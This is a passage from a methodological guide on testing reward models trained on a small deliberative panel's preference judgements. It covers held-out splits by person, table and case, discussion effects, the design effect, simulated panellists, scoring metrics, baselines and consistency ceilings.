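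Holding out panellists does not remove these shortcuts. Suppose two language models wrote the invented panel's responses, one for each side of every pair, and the panellists preferred the first model's response in 80% of their judgements. A predictor that recognised the first model's style would score 80% on all four tests, including the doubly held-out one. But it could not choose between two responses written by the same model, which a reward model has to do when the AI writes several candidates and the system keeps the best.

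Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on data far removed from the training data, for example by holding out whole groups of people or response-generating models. They cite RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which reward models did markedly worse after its makers filtered out prompts similar to those in common training data. Panel organisers can also prevent some of the problem by having a single language model write both responses in each pair, as in Community, and by seating people from every recruitment channel at every table. If everyone at the third table came through a different channel from the other tables, a low score there could be due to the people or to how they were recruited.

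Because the twelve panellists all judged the same cases, the developers can measure the effects of new people and new cases separately. This is harder in PRISM and Community, where people mostly wrote their own prompts. Leaving out a person also removes that person's cases, so researchers cannot easily tell whether the new person or the new cases made prediction harder.

### Keeping the test people out of tuning and filtering

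Developers who compare several training settings need separate held-out data to choose between them, and if they want to claim that the model generalises to new people, that data must also come from separate people. If they compare the settings on the third table's judgements, those four people have influenced the model and are no longer unseen evaluators, even though none of their judgements went into training. The Nemotron report describes the same problem with benchmarks used to choose between versions of a model. If the benchmark questions have leaked into training, the scores are too high and developers may also keep a worse version.

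The developers can avoid this with an inner split, dividing the training block again and choosing the settings inside it. *Beyond Demographics* describes this arrangement for people, with separate groups for training, tuning and the final test. In the invented panel, the training block has two tables and four sets of 40 cases. The developers can train on one table and three of the sets, which gives 4 × 120 = 480 judgements, and compare settings on the other table's 160 judgements of the remaining set. Rotating both the tables and the sets takes 2 × 4 = 8 inner fits for each setting. Comparing five settings in each of the 15 outer fits therefore takes 8 × 5 × 15 = 600 inner fits, plus the 15 outer ones.

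The inner models would also train on only 480 judgements, and the best settings for 480 may not be the best for 1,280. For a panel this small, it is usually better to fix the settings in advance, using published advice or experiments on other data, than to tune them.

If the developers tune, the inner split should match the claim they want to make, because the wrong split can lead them to choose the wrong model. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (Adin, Krainski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a simulated series of 2,000 temperatures. One model estimated each temperature from an imperfect measurement of radiation, and the other relied on neighbouring temperatures. When the researchers left out one temperature at a time, the neighbour model did slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.116 against 0.125. When they also left out the temperatures most closely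 related to the one being predicted, the neighbour model's error rose to 0.30, while the radiation model's was 0.126. In 500 trials of forecasting 100 steps ahead, the radiation model's typical error was 0.334 and the neighbour model's was 0.800. Similarly, a reward model that relies on what it has learned about particular panellists could do better than another model on known evaluators but worse on new people.

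Filtering can also leak information if developers apply the 70% agreement filter before they split the data. Suppose all eight panellists at the first two tables prefer one response and all four at the third table prefer the other. Agreement across the panel is 8 / 12 = 67%, so the filter removes the case. If the third table is held out, the developers have deleted four test judgements that the model would almost certainly have got wrong. They should calculate agreement from the training panellists alone, use it to filter only the training data, and leave the test cases unfiltered.

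### Known clusters and new clusters

Statisticians make the same distinction when they study clusters, which are sets of related observations such as pupils in one school or repeated answers from one person. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) distinguishes conditional prediction, for a new observation in a known cluster, from marginal prediction, for a new cluster.

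In a panel, each evaluator is a cluster of judgements. Suppose that people differ in how much they like direct advice. A simple model of the choice between a direct response and a neutral one is

P(evaluator h prefers the direct response) = σ(d + u_h)

Here d is the part of the score difference that everyone shares, u_h is evaluator h's own leaning, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. For a known evaluator, the model can estimate u_h from past judgements and use it, which is conditional prediction. For an unseen evaluator, it has to average over the leanings people might have:

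P(new evaluator prefers the direct response) = ∫ σ(d + u) p(u) du

The function p(u) describes how common each leaning is. Suppose d is 1, half of all people have a leaning of 2, and the other half have a leaning of −2. The probability is σ(3) ≈ 0.95 for a known evaluator who likes directness and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 for one who dislikes it. For a new person, it is the average of the two, 0.61. If the developers instead assumed the new person had the average leaning of zero, they would get σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and be too confident.

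Merkle and colleagues show that conditional prediction corresponds to leaving out one observation at a time, and marginal prediction corresponds to leaving out a whole cluster. They recommend marginal prediction as the default in psychometrics, because researchers usually want to generalise beyond the people they measured. They warn that users of several popular statistics programs typically get the conditional version without realising it. In their two examples with real data, the choice between conditional and marginal prediction could lead to very different conclusions.

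Leaving out one panellist's judgement of one case is a small-scale random split, and leaving out all of a panellist's judgements tests generalisation to a new person. In both, other people's judgements of the same case remain in the training data, so to test new cases the developers still have to remove whole columns of the grid, each containing every judgement of one case.

Leave-one-group-out cross-validation repeats the marginal test for every group in turn. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, define its score as

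elpd = Σ_j log p(y_j | x_j, D_−j)

A group j can be one panellist or one table. y_j is all of the group's judgements, x_j is the cases it judged, and D_−j is the data without that group. Elpd is short for expected log predictive density, and a higher value is better.

The formula treats a group's judgements together because they are related. Suppose a new evaluator judges two cases like the one above. The chance that they choose the direct response both times is the average of 0.95² and 0.27², or about 0.49. Multiplying 0.61 by 0.61 gives about 0.37, which is too low because someone who chooses the direct response once probably likes directness and will choose it again.

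The most direct way to calculate this score is to refit the model once for each group. That takes three fits for three tables or twelve for twelve panellists, but requires a lot of computation with thousands of people. Riha and colleagues compare eleven methods, most of which avoid refitting by taking plausible parameter values from a model fitted to everyone and reweighting them to approximate a fit without group j. Values that explain group j's judgements well receive less weight, since those judgements should no longer influence the fit.

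The standard version of this shortcut often fails because it keeps the estimates of the missing group's own leaning, which come from the judgements that are supposed to be missing. Riha and colleagues found that averaging over all possible leanings before reweighting made the results much more reliable. The Laplace method, a fast approximation of that average, was often the most efficient but could be biased, while bridge sampling was slower but more accurate. Even full refitting could give unreliable scores when the averaging was crude.

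These methods are for Bayesian models with separate parameters for each group. Developers could use them on a small statistical model fitted to a reward model's scores, but they would still have to retrain the reward model. If the reward model was trained on all twelve panellists' judgements, leaving one panellist out of the small model would not remove that person's influence from the scores.

Kernel ridge regression is a simpler method that can predict judgements from similarities between cases and between people. *Efficient Pairwise Learning Using Kernel Ridge Regression* (2016) gives exact formulas that replace refitting for all four combinations of known and new rows and columns. *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) adds that separate models for each task can handle new instances but not new tasks, because nothing connects one task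 to another. Similarly, twelve separate models, one for each panellist, could predict judgements on new cases but not the judgements of a thirteenth person.

### A procedure for the invented panel

1. Write down whose judgements the AI should predict. Choose the case-held-out test for the twelve panellists and the doubly held-out test for anyone else.
2. Record the panellist, table, case, topic, response-generating models, recruitment channel and date for every judgement.
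3. Read the 200 prompts and group those that are close in meaning or share a response. Put each group, or each whole topic, into one of five sets of about 40 cases.
4. Fix the training settings before looking at any test score. If that is impossible, choose them with an inner split that holds out a table and a set of cases within the training block.
5. Take one table and one set of cases out of the grid. Apply any filter for agreement to the remaining 1,280 judgements only, and train the reward model on what is left.
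6. Predict the 320 case-held-out, 640 person-held-out and 160 doubly held-out judgements, and save every prediction with its labels.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for the other 14 combinations of table and case set, starting each time from the same untrained reward model.
8. Run the copying predictor on the same splits. It should score about 50% on new cases. If it does better, look for cases that appear twice.
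9. Repeat the test with one response-generating model held out, and do the same for a recruitment wave if there was more than one.
10. Report the average for each test separately, along with the number of people, tables and cases behind it.
11. Train the final reward model on all 200 cases and all twelve panellists. If the test scores lead to any change in the method, collect judgements from new people on new cases before claiming a doubly held-out result for the revised version.

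## Allowing for the effects of discussion

The procedure for the invented panel holds out a whole table at a time because people who discuss cases together change one another's minds. Suppose Ana, a panellist, tells her table that her father stopped drinking after she confronted him. The other three had preferred the response that leaves the choice open, but after hearing her, all four prefer the one that recommends a conversation. If the developers remove only Ana's judgements from training, the three judgements that her story changed will remain. The reward model will probably predict Ana correctly, but only because it was trained on the judgements of people she had persuaded.

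Her story might also affect how those three people judge other cases about families, so removing this one case would not remove all of her influence. The four matching judgements are weak evidence that most people would agree, since they may all reflect one person's experience.

People who say nothing can be influenced too. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,232 statements from an online event in which 617 people discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. A language model rated each statement as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In groups whose average rating was one point higher, members' opinions moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. For members who had not spoken about that proposal, the figure was 1.19 points. The data are observational, and the briefing materials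 may have moved both speakers and listeners. Even so, developers should not assume that a quiet panellist's second judgement is independent of the discussion.

### The group-held-out test

In a group-held-out test, developers leave the judgements of everyone who took part in one discussion out of the training data, then measure how well the model predicts those judgements.

The copying predictor, which repeats the majority choice it finds in the training data, shows why holding out one person at a time is not enough. Suppose that it now copies the panellist's own table when it can, and otherwise copies the other tables. As before, the panel is unanimous on 120 cases and splits nine to three on 80. The predictor's accuracy depends on where the three dissenters sat:

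| Seating of the three dissenters | One panellist held out at a time | One table held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| All at one table | 96.7% | 90% |
| One at each table | 90% | 90% |

When the three dissenters sit at the same table and the developers hold out one of them, the other two outvote the fourth person at the table, so the predictor gets the held-out dissenter right. It gets only the fourth panellist wrong, so it predicts eleven of the twelve judgements correctly on each divided case, and its overall accuracy is (120 × 12 + 80 × 11) / 2,400 = 96.7%. When the developers hold out the whole table, the predictor can only copy the other tables, so it gets all three dissenters wrong.

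People at the same table may agree more than people at different tables, by the 6.7 points reported, because discussion brought them together or because like-minded people chose to sit together. The second explanation is possible in the Montréal street study. *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) reports that participants chose their own groups, although the researchers tried to keep each one diverse. Developers can check for the same gap in the judgements made before discussion. If it is already there, seating is the likelier explanation. Organisers can largely avoid the problem by assigning seats at random.

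The test also requires tables to stay separate until everyone has judged the cases twice. Goyal and colleagues studied two other events in which each person could join up to four sessions, with rooms assigned at random at the start of each. This exposes people to more points of view, but they take arguments from one room to the next. If the invented panel did the same, holding out one table would leave people in the training set who had already heard that table's arguments. The developers would have to hold out everyone connected through a shared discussion, which could soon mean the whole panel.

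When a panel meets as one group, all its members hear the same discussion, so holding out some of them doesn't test how another group would have decided. Developers can still test the AI on held-out cases, but they need a second group to find out whether other people, with a different first speaker, would have reached the same view.

The Montréal study had three focus groups, so its researchers could have trained on two and tested on the third. Mushkani instead reports a test on held-out images, which does not show how a fourth group would have rated the same streets.

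### Recording private judgements and collective verdicts

A panel can produce three records of the same case: each member's private judgement before discussion, each member's private judgement after it, and the group's agreed verdict. Each suits a different prediction target.

| Record | Target it serves | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgement before discussion | People who have not deliberated | Contains nothing that panellists learned from one another |
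| Private judgement after discussion | Individual panellists, or the members of a fresh panel | Judgements from the same table are related |
| Collective verdict | The panel as a body | One verdict per table, with any dissent hidden |

If the invented panel's tables had also agreed on verdicts, there would be only 600 of them, one for each table and case.

A group's rating can differ considerably from the average of its members' individual ratings. In *Street Review* (2025), individual ratings of one Montréal street, Vivian Avenue, averaged 2.067 on a four-point scale of inclusivity, while the group rating was 2.6. Participants did not rate the images alone again after agreeing on a shared rating, so the higher group rating could mean that people had changed their minds or that some had given way without being convinced.

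In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a live audience of 5,180 people for numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, agreed on an answer in groups of five and then answered alone again. Their final private answers were closer to the group's agreed answer than to the average of its members' first answers. Organisers who want private judgements that a formal verdict has not influenced should collect them after the discussion but before the panel decides.

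Comparing members' first private judgements with their later ones shows what the discussion added. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two claims was correct before and after they read a debate between AI systems. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With only the second figure, readers could not tell whether the debate had helped or people had already known the answers.

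Developers can use both rounds of private judgements to find out whether an AI has learned anything from deliberation. They train one reward model on the judgements from before discussion and another on those from after it, using the same divisions of the data. They then test both on new cases judged by a held-out table. Suppose the invented panel's results are:

| Training judgements | Accuracy on the held-out table's judgements before discussion | Accuracy on its judgements after discussion |
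|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 74% | 70% |
| After discussion | 70% | 76% |

The second model is six points better at predicting the held-out table's judgements after discussion, although it was trained on none of them. The most likely explanation is that similar facts or arguments came up at every table. Second judgements might also be more careful and so make better training data, but then the second model should have done better in both columns, and it did worse in the first. If it had done better only with panellists whose judgements it was trained on, and not with the held-out table, that would have suggested that discussion moved each table's judgements in a different direction.

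Every record needs a table number and a time. Some panels judge a case, discuss it and judge it again before moving on. By the twentieth case, the judgements labelled "before discussion" come from people who have already discussed nineteen other cases. The invented panel avoids this by completing all 2,400 first judgements before anyone talks. If a panel does work case by case, the table numbers and times at least let the developers check whether first judgements at the same table become more alike as the day goes on.

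The reasons people disagreed are also worth recording. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the Montréal work, proposes a "disagreement log" that lists where evaluators differ, their reasons and the implications for the decision. For a reward model, such a log could help developers tell whether people at a table disagreed about a fact in the prompt or about what the AI ought to value.

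### How much of the change comes from discussion

People often give a different answer when asked again, even if they haven't discussed the question. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,173 people in the United States for their opinion of a policy three times, first at the start, then after seven minutes of a solitary activity, and finally after a discussion in groups of three. Of those who spent the seven minutes watching an irrelevant video, 17.4% changed their answer on the seven-point scale before any discussion. The figure was 23.0% for people who wrote down their thoughts and 30.1% for people who talked the issue through with a chatbot designed to ask neutral questions.

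By the end of the discussion, all three sets of people had moved about the same distance from their first answers, an average of 0.73 to 0.79 points. Private reflection seems to have brought forward some of the change that would otherwise have happened in the group. Li and colleagues also cite Goodin and Niemeyer's research on citizens' juries, in which attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussions. A panellist's two judgements may therefore differ because of the briefing or the time to think, as well as because of the other panellists.

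Goyal and colleagues had a better comparison in two online events run with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed the rules for virtual worlds, and in 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. Control groups of 6,101 and 1,094 people answered the same surveys twice without any briefing or discussion.

The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom, which they call opinion mixing. If everyone becomes slightly more favourable to a proposal, the average changes but the order of people from least to most favourable does not. They measured changes in that order with Kendall's τ, which is the average over all pairs of people, counting +1 if the two stay in the same order and −1 if they swap. A τ of 1 means nobody changed places, and the share of pairs that kept their order is (1 + τ)/2.

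In the 2022 event, the median τ across questions was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the controls, so about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation and 65% without it. In 2023, the figures were 0.327 and 0.385, or about 66% and 69%. There was more mixing with deliberation than without it on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023, which is strong evidence that deliberation has an effect. But most of the mixing also occurred in the control groups, who had only filled in the same survey twice, so without them it would have been easy to attribute all of it to deliberation.

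A small panel can get a similar comparison by leaving some cases undiscussed. Navajas and colleagues asked their audience eight questions twice, but let groups discuss only four of them. Averaging people's second answers was less than 3% more accurate than averaging their first for the undiscussed questions, and the improvement was much larger for the discussed ones. The organisers of the invented panel could have its members judge 40 of the 200 cases twice without discussing them. If 5% of judgements changed on those cases and 15% on the discussed cases, discussion would account for roughly ten of the 15 percentage points. The undiscussed cases should be on separate topics, because an argument about one family dispute could easily influence how people judge another.

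How much people change their minds also depends on what they disagree about. Mushkani and colleagues found that discussion in the Montréal groups cleared up some factual misunderstandings, such as whether a street had ramps, but disagreements rooted in identity or cultural experience persisted. If a panel's changes of mind come mostly from corrected facts, they are more likely to recur in another panel, since anyone who notices the same fact has the same reason to change. A change that depends on one member's personal story may not recur.

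### Agreement within tables and between them

Discussion can increase agreement within each table while reducing agreement between tables. Suppose three tables each start out divided three to one on a case, with the same majority view. After discussion, two tables unanimously adopt that view, but at the third the lone dissenter persuades the other three, so the tables now disagree.

In the 280 groups that supplied complete answers, Navajas and colleagues found that the spread of answers within groups fell after discussion, while the spread between the groups' averages rose. In *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014), an experiment with groups of nurses, students and homemakers, the standard deviation of the groups' averages also rose, from 5.40 before discussion to 7.63 after it. The groups that reached a consensus tended to move further in the direction they already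 leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation.

Group members' opinions also moved closer together in Li and colleagues' experiment. Across 391 groups of three, the gap between the most extreme members shrank by an average of 0.37 points after the irrelevant video, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. But every group held a discussion, so the experiment cannot show how much the gap would have shrunk if people had answered again without one.

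Goyal and colleagues' control groups usually converged slightly without any discussion. In 2022, the overall spread of opinion among the controls rose on only two questions. Among people who deliberated, it fell on 43 of the 71 questions and rose on 28. In 2023, it fell on 40 of 44 questions for those who deliberated. These figures describe all the participants together, so they do not separate agreement within rooms from agreement between rooms. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation, of which about half reported an increase in polarisation and half a decrease.

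Developers have no general rule for predicting whether another panel would agree with theirs. Near-unanimity within one panel is particularly poor evidence that another would agree, because discussion often produces it whatever conclusion the panel reaches. Agreement between panels that have had no contact with each other is much better evidence.

Navajas and colleagues' experiment shows the value of holding separate discussions. Averaging the final answers of people from different groups gave an error 26% smaller than averaging the same number of answers from complete groups of five. The average of five people's answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers. The improvement may not be the same size for a panel, because the experiment's questions had correct answers and most cases before a panel do not. But the statistical reason for the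 improvement applies to any average of judgements from people who have influenced one another.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians use the design effect to calculate how much information is lost when people come in related groups. Suppose the developers want to estimate the model's average accuracy across panellists. Each panellist's mean score is the share of their judgements that the model predicted correctly. Let σ² be the variance of these scores and k the number of people at each table. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tables. If ρ is 0, the scores of people at the same table are no more alike than those of people at different tables, and if it is 1, everyone at a table has the same score.

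The average score at one table varies partly because tables differ and partly because the people at a table differ:

variance of a table's average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For k independent people, the variance would be σ²/k. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which shared tables increase that variance. Dividing the number of panellists by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same precision.

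With four people at each table and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The twelve panellists therefore count as 12/1.9, or about 6.3 independent people. With ρ fixed at 0.3, other ways of seating them would give:

| Seating of twelve panellists | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Four tables of three | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| Three tables of four | 1.9 | 6.3 |
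| Two tables of six | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| One group of twelve | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Adding people to existing tables soon helps very little. At ρ = 0.3, three tables can never count as more than 3/0.3 = 10 independent people, however large they are, but six tables of four count as 12.6. An organiser with three tables of four who can recruit twelve more panellists would therefore do better to start three new tables than to enlarge the existing ones. However, people at very small tables hear fewer points of view, and ρ may change with the size of the table.

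Developers have to estimate ρ from differences between tables. Suppose the model's average accuracy is 84%, 88% and 92% at the three tables, and scores within each table have a variance of 23.6 (a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points). The variance of the three table averages is 16. Each average covers only four people, so 23.6/4 = 5.9 of that variance would be expected even if tables made no difference. The remaining 10.1 is the estimated variance between tables, so ρ is 10.1 / (10.1 + 23.6), or about 0.3.

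Three tables give only a rough estimate of ρ. If seating had no effect and scores followed a normal distribution, the table averages would still differ this much about one time in eight. With one group of twelve, there is no variance between tables, so ρ cannot be estimated. The figure of 2.8 in the last row assumes that ρ is 0.3 there too, which the panel's own data cannot test.

The design effect also misses anything that influences every table in the same way. If one facilitator steers all three tables towards cautious responses, the tables' scores may be very similar and ρ close to 0. The panel would then count as nearly twelve independent people, even though a different facilitator might have produced different judgements. Using a different facilitator at each table would make this influence visible as a difference between tables.

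### Simulated discussions

Extra discussion groups are expensive, so developers may be tempted to have language models play the panellists. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with recorded discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of several cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao used 400 groups to set up the simulation and kept another 100 for the test. For each person in a test group, one simulated participant started with the answer that person gave before the discussion. The simulated participants then discussed the puzzle and gave final answers.

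About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and depending on how Shao counted them, between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups when a DeepSeek model ran in its ordinary chat setting and 95.6% in its reasoning setting. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second comparison, based on the answers that people in 98 groups submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

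The excess agreement was not a sign of better reasoning. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with ordinary words, 98.7% of the groups in the reasoning setting still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The agreement also did not always come from discussion, since with the original puzzle 91% of the groups in the reasoning setting agreed even when the participants could not see one another's messages. The participants were copies of one model solving the same puzzle, so their agreement is weak evidence about how people influence one another.

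Mushkani and colleagues tried a simpler simulation, using a formula that gave more weight to groups of residents whose ratings differed from the rest. For Vivian Avenue, the formula moved the average from 2.067 to 2.224, but the real discussions ended at 2.6. It produced less than a third of the change, though one street is too little to judge the method.

A simulated table is therefore a poor substitute for a held-out table of people. If its members agree too readily, developers will overestimate how alike tablemates become, and if every table uses the same model, they may also overestimate how often separate tables agree. They cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement, because simulated participants may agree too much on some tasks and too little on others. When five classroom groups, 20 people in all, discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, Shao's simulated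 participants were less willing to change their opinions than the real ones were. That trial is too small to settle the matter, but its subject is closer to a panel's cases than a logic puzzle is.

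## Choosing the score, the baselines and the ceiling

After a test, the developers have to decide how to compare the reward model's predictions with the held-out judgements that people made. An accuracy of 76% is impressive if people are inconsistent and simple methods get 55%, but poor if always picking the more common answer gets 80%.

### Individuals, majorities and the spread of judgements

Suppose the invented panel splits seven to five on whether to confront a parent about drinking. Seven panellists prefer the direct response, which recommends a conversation, and five prefer the neutral one, which leaves the choice open. A model could try to predict each panellist's judgement, the majority verdict, or the spread, meaning the share of panellists who prefer each response. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another:

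| Model's prediction | Panellists predicted correctly | Majority verdict | Predicted share for the direct response (actual share 58%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of "direct" for everyone | 7 of 12 | Right | 95% |
| 58% chance of "direct" for everyone | 7 of 12 | Right | 58% |
| "Neutral" for the five who chose it and for two of the other seven | 10 of 12 | Wrong | 42% |
| "Direct" for seven people, including all five who chose "neutral" | 2 of 12 | Right | 58% |

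The model that predicts ten panellists' judgements correctly still gets the verdict wrong, because both of its errors are about panellists in the majority. The model in the last row gets the verdict and the spread exactly right but is wrong about almost every panellist.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 papers on disagreement between evaluators and finds that researchers have moved from predicting a single agreed answer towards predicting the answers of individuals and groups and, more recently, the whole spread of answers. Scores for these targets are not comparable, so *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) labels every table of results with the target it uses.

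A simple way to score the spread is to average the gap between the predicted and actual shares over all cases. In this case, the gap is 37 percentage points for the model that gives everyone a 95% chance and zero for the model that gives everyone 58%, although the two models are equally accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 studies of "digital twins", language models set up to answer as particular people would. It reports the twins' accuracy for individuals separately from how much their answers vary compared with the people's answers.

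If evaluators give ratings instead of choosing between two responses, developers can also calculate two correlations, as *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) does. The first is across people on the same question and measures how well the model predicts who will give higher ratings. The second is across questions for the same person. A reward model that ignores identity can do well on the second, but it predicts the same rating for everyone on any one question, so it cannot distinguish between people.

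### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy is the share of judgements for which the model gave the higher probability to the response the person chose. It is easy to understand, but it treats a 51% prediction and a 99% prediction alike. Log loss takes the probabilities into account:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)]

N is the number of judgements, p is the model's probability that the person prefers the direct response, and z is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Developers minimise the same loss in training, but here they calculate it on held-out judgements. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

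Suppose two models each predict ten judgements and get eight right. The first gives its preferred answer a probability of 80% every time, so its log loss is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50. The second gives 99% every time, and its two confident errors raise its log loss to about 0.93. That is worse than the 0.69 a coin toss would score, even though both models are 80% accurate.

The 80% model is also well calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. To check calibration, developers group the predictions by probability and compare each group's average prediction with how often people made the predicted choice. A model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between cases. If 58% of all judgements favour the direct response, for example, a model could achieve this by giving that response a 58% chance in every case. Log loss penalises both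 poor calibration and failure to distinguish between cases, so developers should report it alongside accuracy.

Ratings need a different score. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* defines accuracy as 1 minus the absolute error divided by the scale's range, so predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Always answering 4 on that scale scores at least 0.5, so comparing scores with a baseline is even more important for ratings than for two-way choices.

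### Averaging by person

Each member of the invented panel judged the same number of cases, so every panellist counts equally in the overall accuracy. Outsiders recruited for a later test may judge different numbers of cases. Suppose one enthusiast judges 200 cases and the model gets 95% of them right, while nine other people judge 20 cases each and the model gets 60% right. Pooling all 380 judgements gives an accuracy of 78%. Averaging the model's accuracy for each of the ten people gives 63.5%, which is a much better guide to how the model would do with someone new.

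The average over people can still hide someone whose judgements the model predicts badly. If the model is 90% accurate for eleven panellists and 30% accurate for the twelfth, the mean is 85%, yet reversing the model's predictions for the twelfth panellist would be more accurate. With a panel this small, developers can publish all twelve scores. With a larger panel, they can report the mean alongside the average for the tenth or quarter of panellists with the lowest scores.

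The lowest score in a group will be low partly by chance. If the model's true accuracy were 85% for all twelve panellists and each judged 40 test cases, the lowest score would average about 75%. Developers should check the model's score for a particular panellist on other cases before concluding that it fails that person.

### Baselines a model has to beat

| Baseline | What a model that beats it has learned | Where it applies |
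|---|---|---|
| The commoner answer: always pick the kind of response that won more often in training | More than a general tendency | Every test |
| A model that sees only the case and ignores who is judging | Something about individual people | Every test |
| The average of the training evaluators' judgements of the case | How the tested people differ from the training evaluators | Cases that appeared in training |
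| The majority of the other people who judged the case | Something about the person that the others' judgements do not reveal | Any case that several people judged |

A baseline that always gives the more common answer can be hard to beat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of AI responses to their own questions, in which one response drew on remembered personal information and the other did not. A language model that judged the pairs directly matched people's choices 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both scores were above chance but close to the baseline's. A reward model trained for the task reached 72.8% on people who were not in its training data. These figures cover only pairs on which people had a strong preference, so they aren't comparable with scores on unfiltered data.

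The case-only baseline matters when developers claim that their model has learned how individual panellists judge. A standard reward model ignores which panellist made each judgement, so developers can train one on the same data and compare it with their own model. If they claim only to predict the panel's verdict, a case-only model is itself a good candidate for the task.

Averages and majorities must leave out the person being tested. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people had judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. Higashi divided the people into ten sets for cross-validation, so that each person was an unseen evaluator once, and calculated the baseline, a population average, from only the nine training sets. Including the tested person would have raised the baseline's score by about 0.03, because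 the average would have contained the judgement it was supposed to predict.

That is small, but so are the improvements researchers look for. On faces, models that adapted to each person beat the population by only 0.02 to 0.04 in correlation, so a baseline inflated by 0.03 could have hidden most of that gain. Higashi calculated every model's score for each person before comparing models, so people with many ratings did not dominate the results.

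The problem can be worse with a small panel, where one person's judgement makes up a twelfth of the average. On the case that split seven to five, predicting each panellist from the average of all twelve gives a log loss of 0.68, slightly better than a coin toss. If the developers leave the tested panellist out of the average, someone who prefers the direct response agrees with six of the other eleven, and someone who prefers the neutral one agrees with only four. The log loss then rises to 0.78, worse than a coin toss. For a group-held-out test, the developers should leave the person's whole table out of the average.

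New cases have no training judgements to average, so Higashi fitted a simple model that estimated the population's average rating from features of the image or text. The developers of the panel's AI can still use the majority of the other panellists as a comparison if they calculate it from the test judgements. This shows how well someone who already knew what the others thought could guess each panellist's judgement. The majority is always wrong on a case that splits six to six, because removing one person leaves a majority for the other side, so developers should report tied cases separately.

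### How often people repeat their own judgements

No model can perfectly predict people who sometimes give different answers to the same case. The ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this inconsistency. To estimate it, the organisers can ask the panellists to judge some cases again a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers.

Suppose 82% of the repeated judgements match. Let q be the probability that a panellist gives their more usual answer to a case. If the two occasions are independent, the panellist gives that answer twice with probability q² and the other answer twice with probability (1 − q)², so

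q² + (1 − q)² = 0.82

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.82 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9

The best possible predictor always gives the panellist's more common answer and is right 90% of the time. This ceiling is higher than the rate at which the panellist repeats their own answer, because either answer can vary in a repeat, but the predictor's answer is fixed.

This calculation assumes that q is the same for every case and every person. If it varies, 90% is an upper bound:

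| Consistency across cases | Repeat rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 on every case | 82% | 90% |
| q = 1 on half of the cases and 0.76 on the other half | 82% | 88% |
| q = 1 on 64% of the cases and 0.5 on the rest | 82% | 82% |

In the formula, q rises more slowly as the repeat rate goes up. Consistent cases therefore raise the average ceiling by less than inconsistent cases lower it, so a set of cases with differing repeat rates has a lower ceiling than a uniform set with the same average repeat rate. The ceiling cannot fall below the repeat rate, so if the repeat rate is 82%, the ceiling is between 82% and 90%.

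Consistency varies a great deal between cases and between people. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the questions on up to ten days over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave their more usual answer at least 99% of the time on uncontroversial cases but only 86–88% on controversial ones, where individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. These percentages estimate q directly, although they run slightly high. Someone who tossed a coin on each of 20 repeats would appear to have a q of about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. The ceiling should therefore be lower for a panel that mostly judges difficult cases than for one that judges easy cases.

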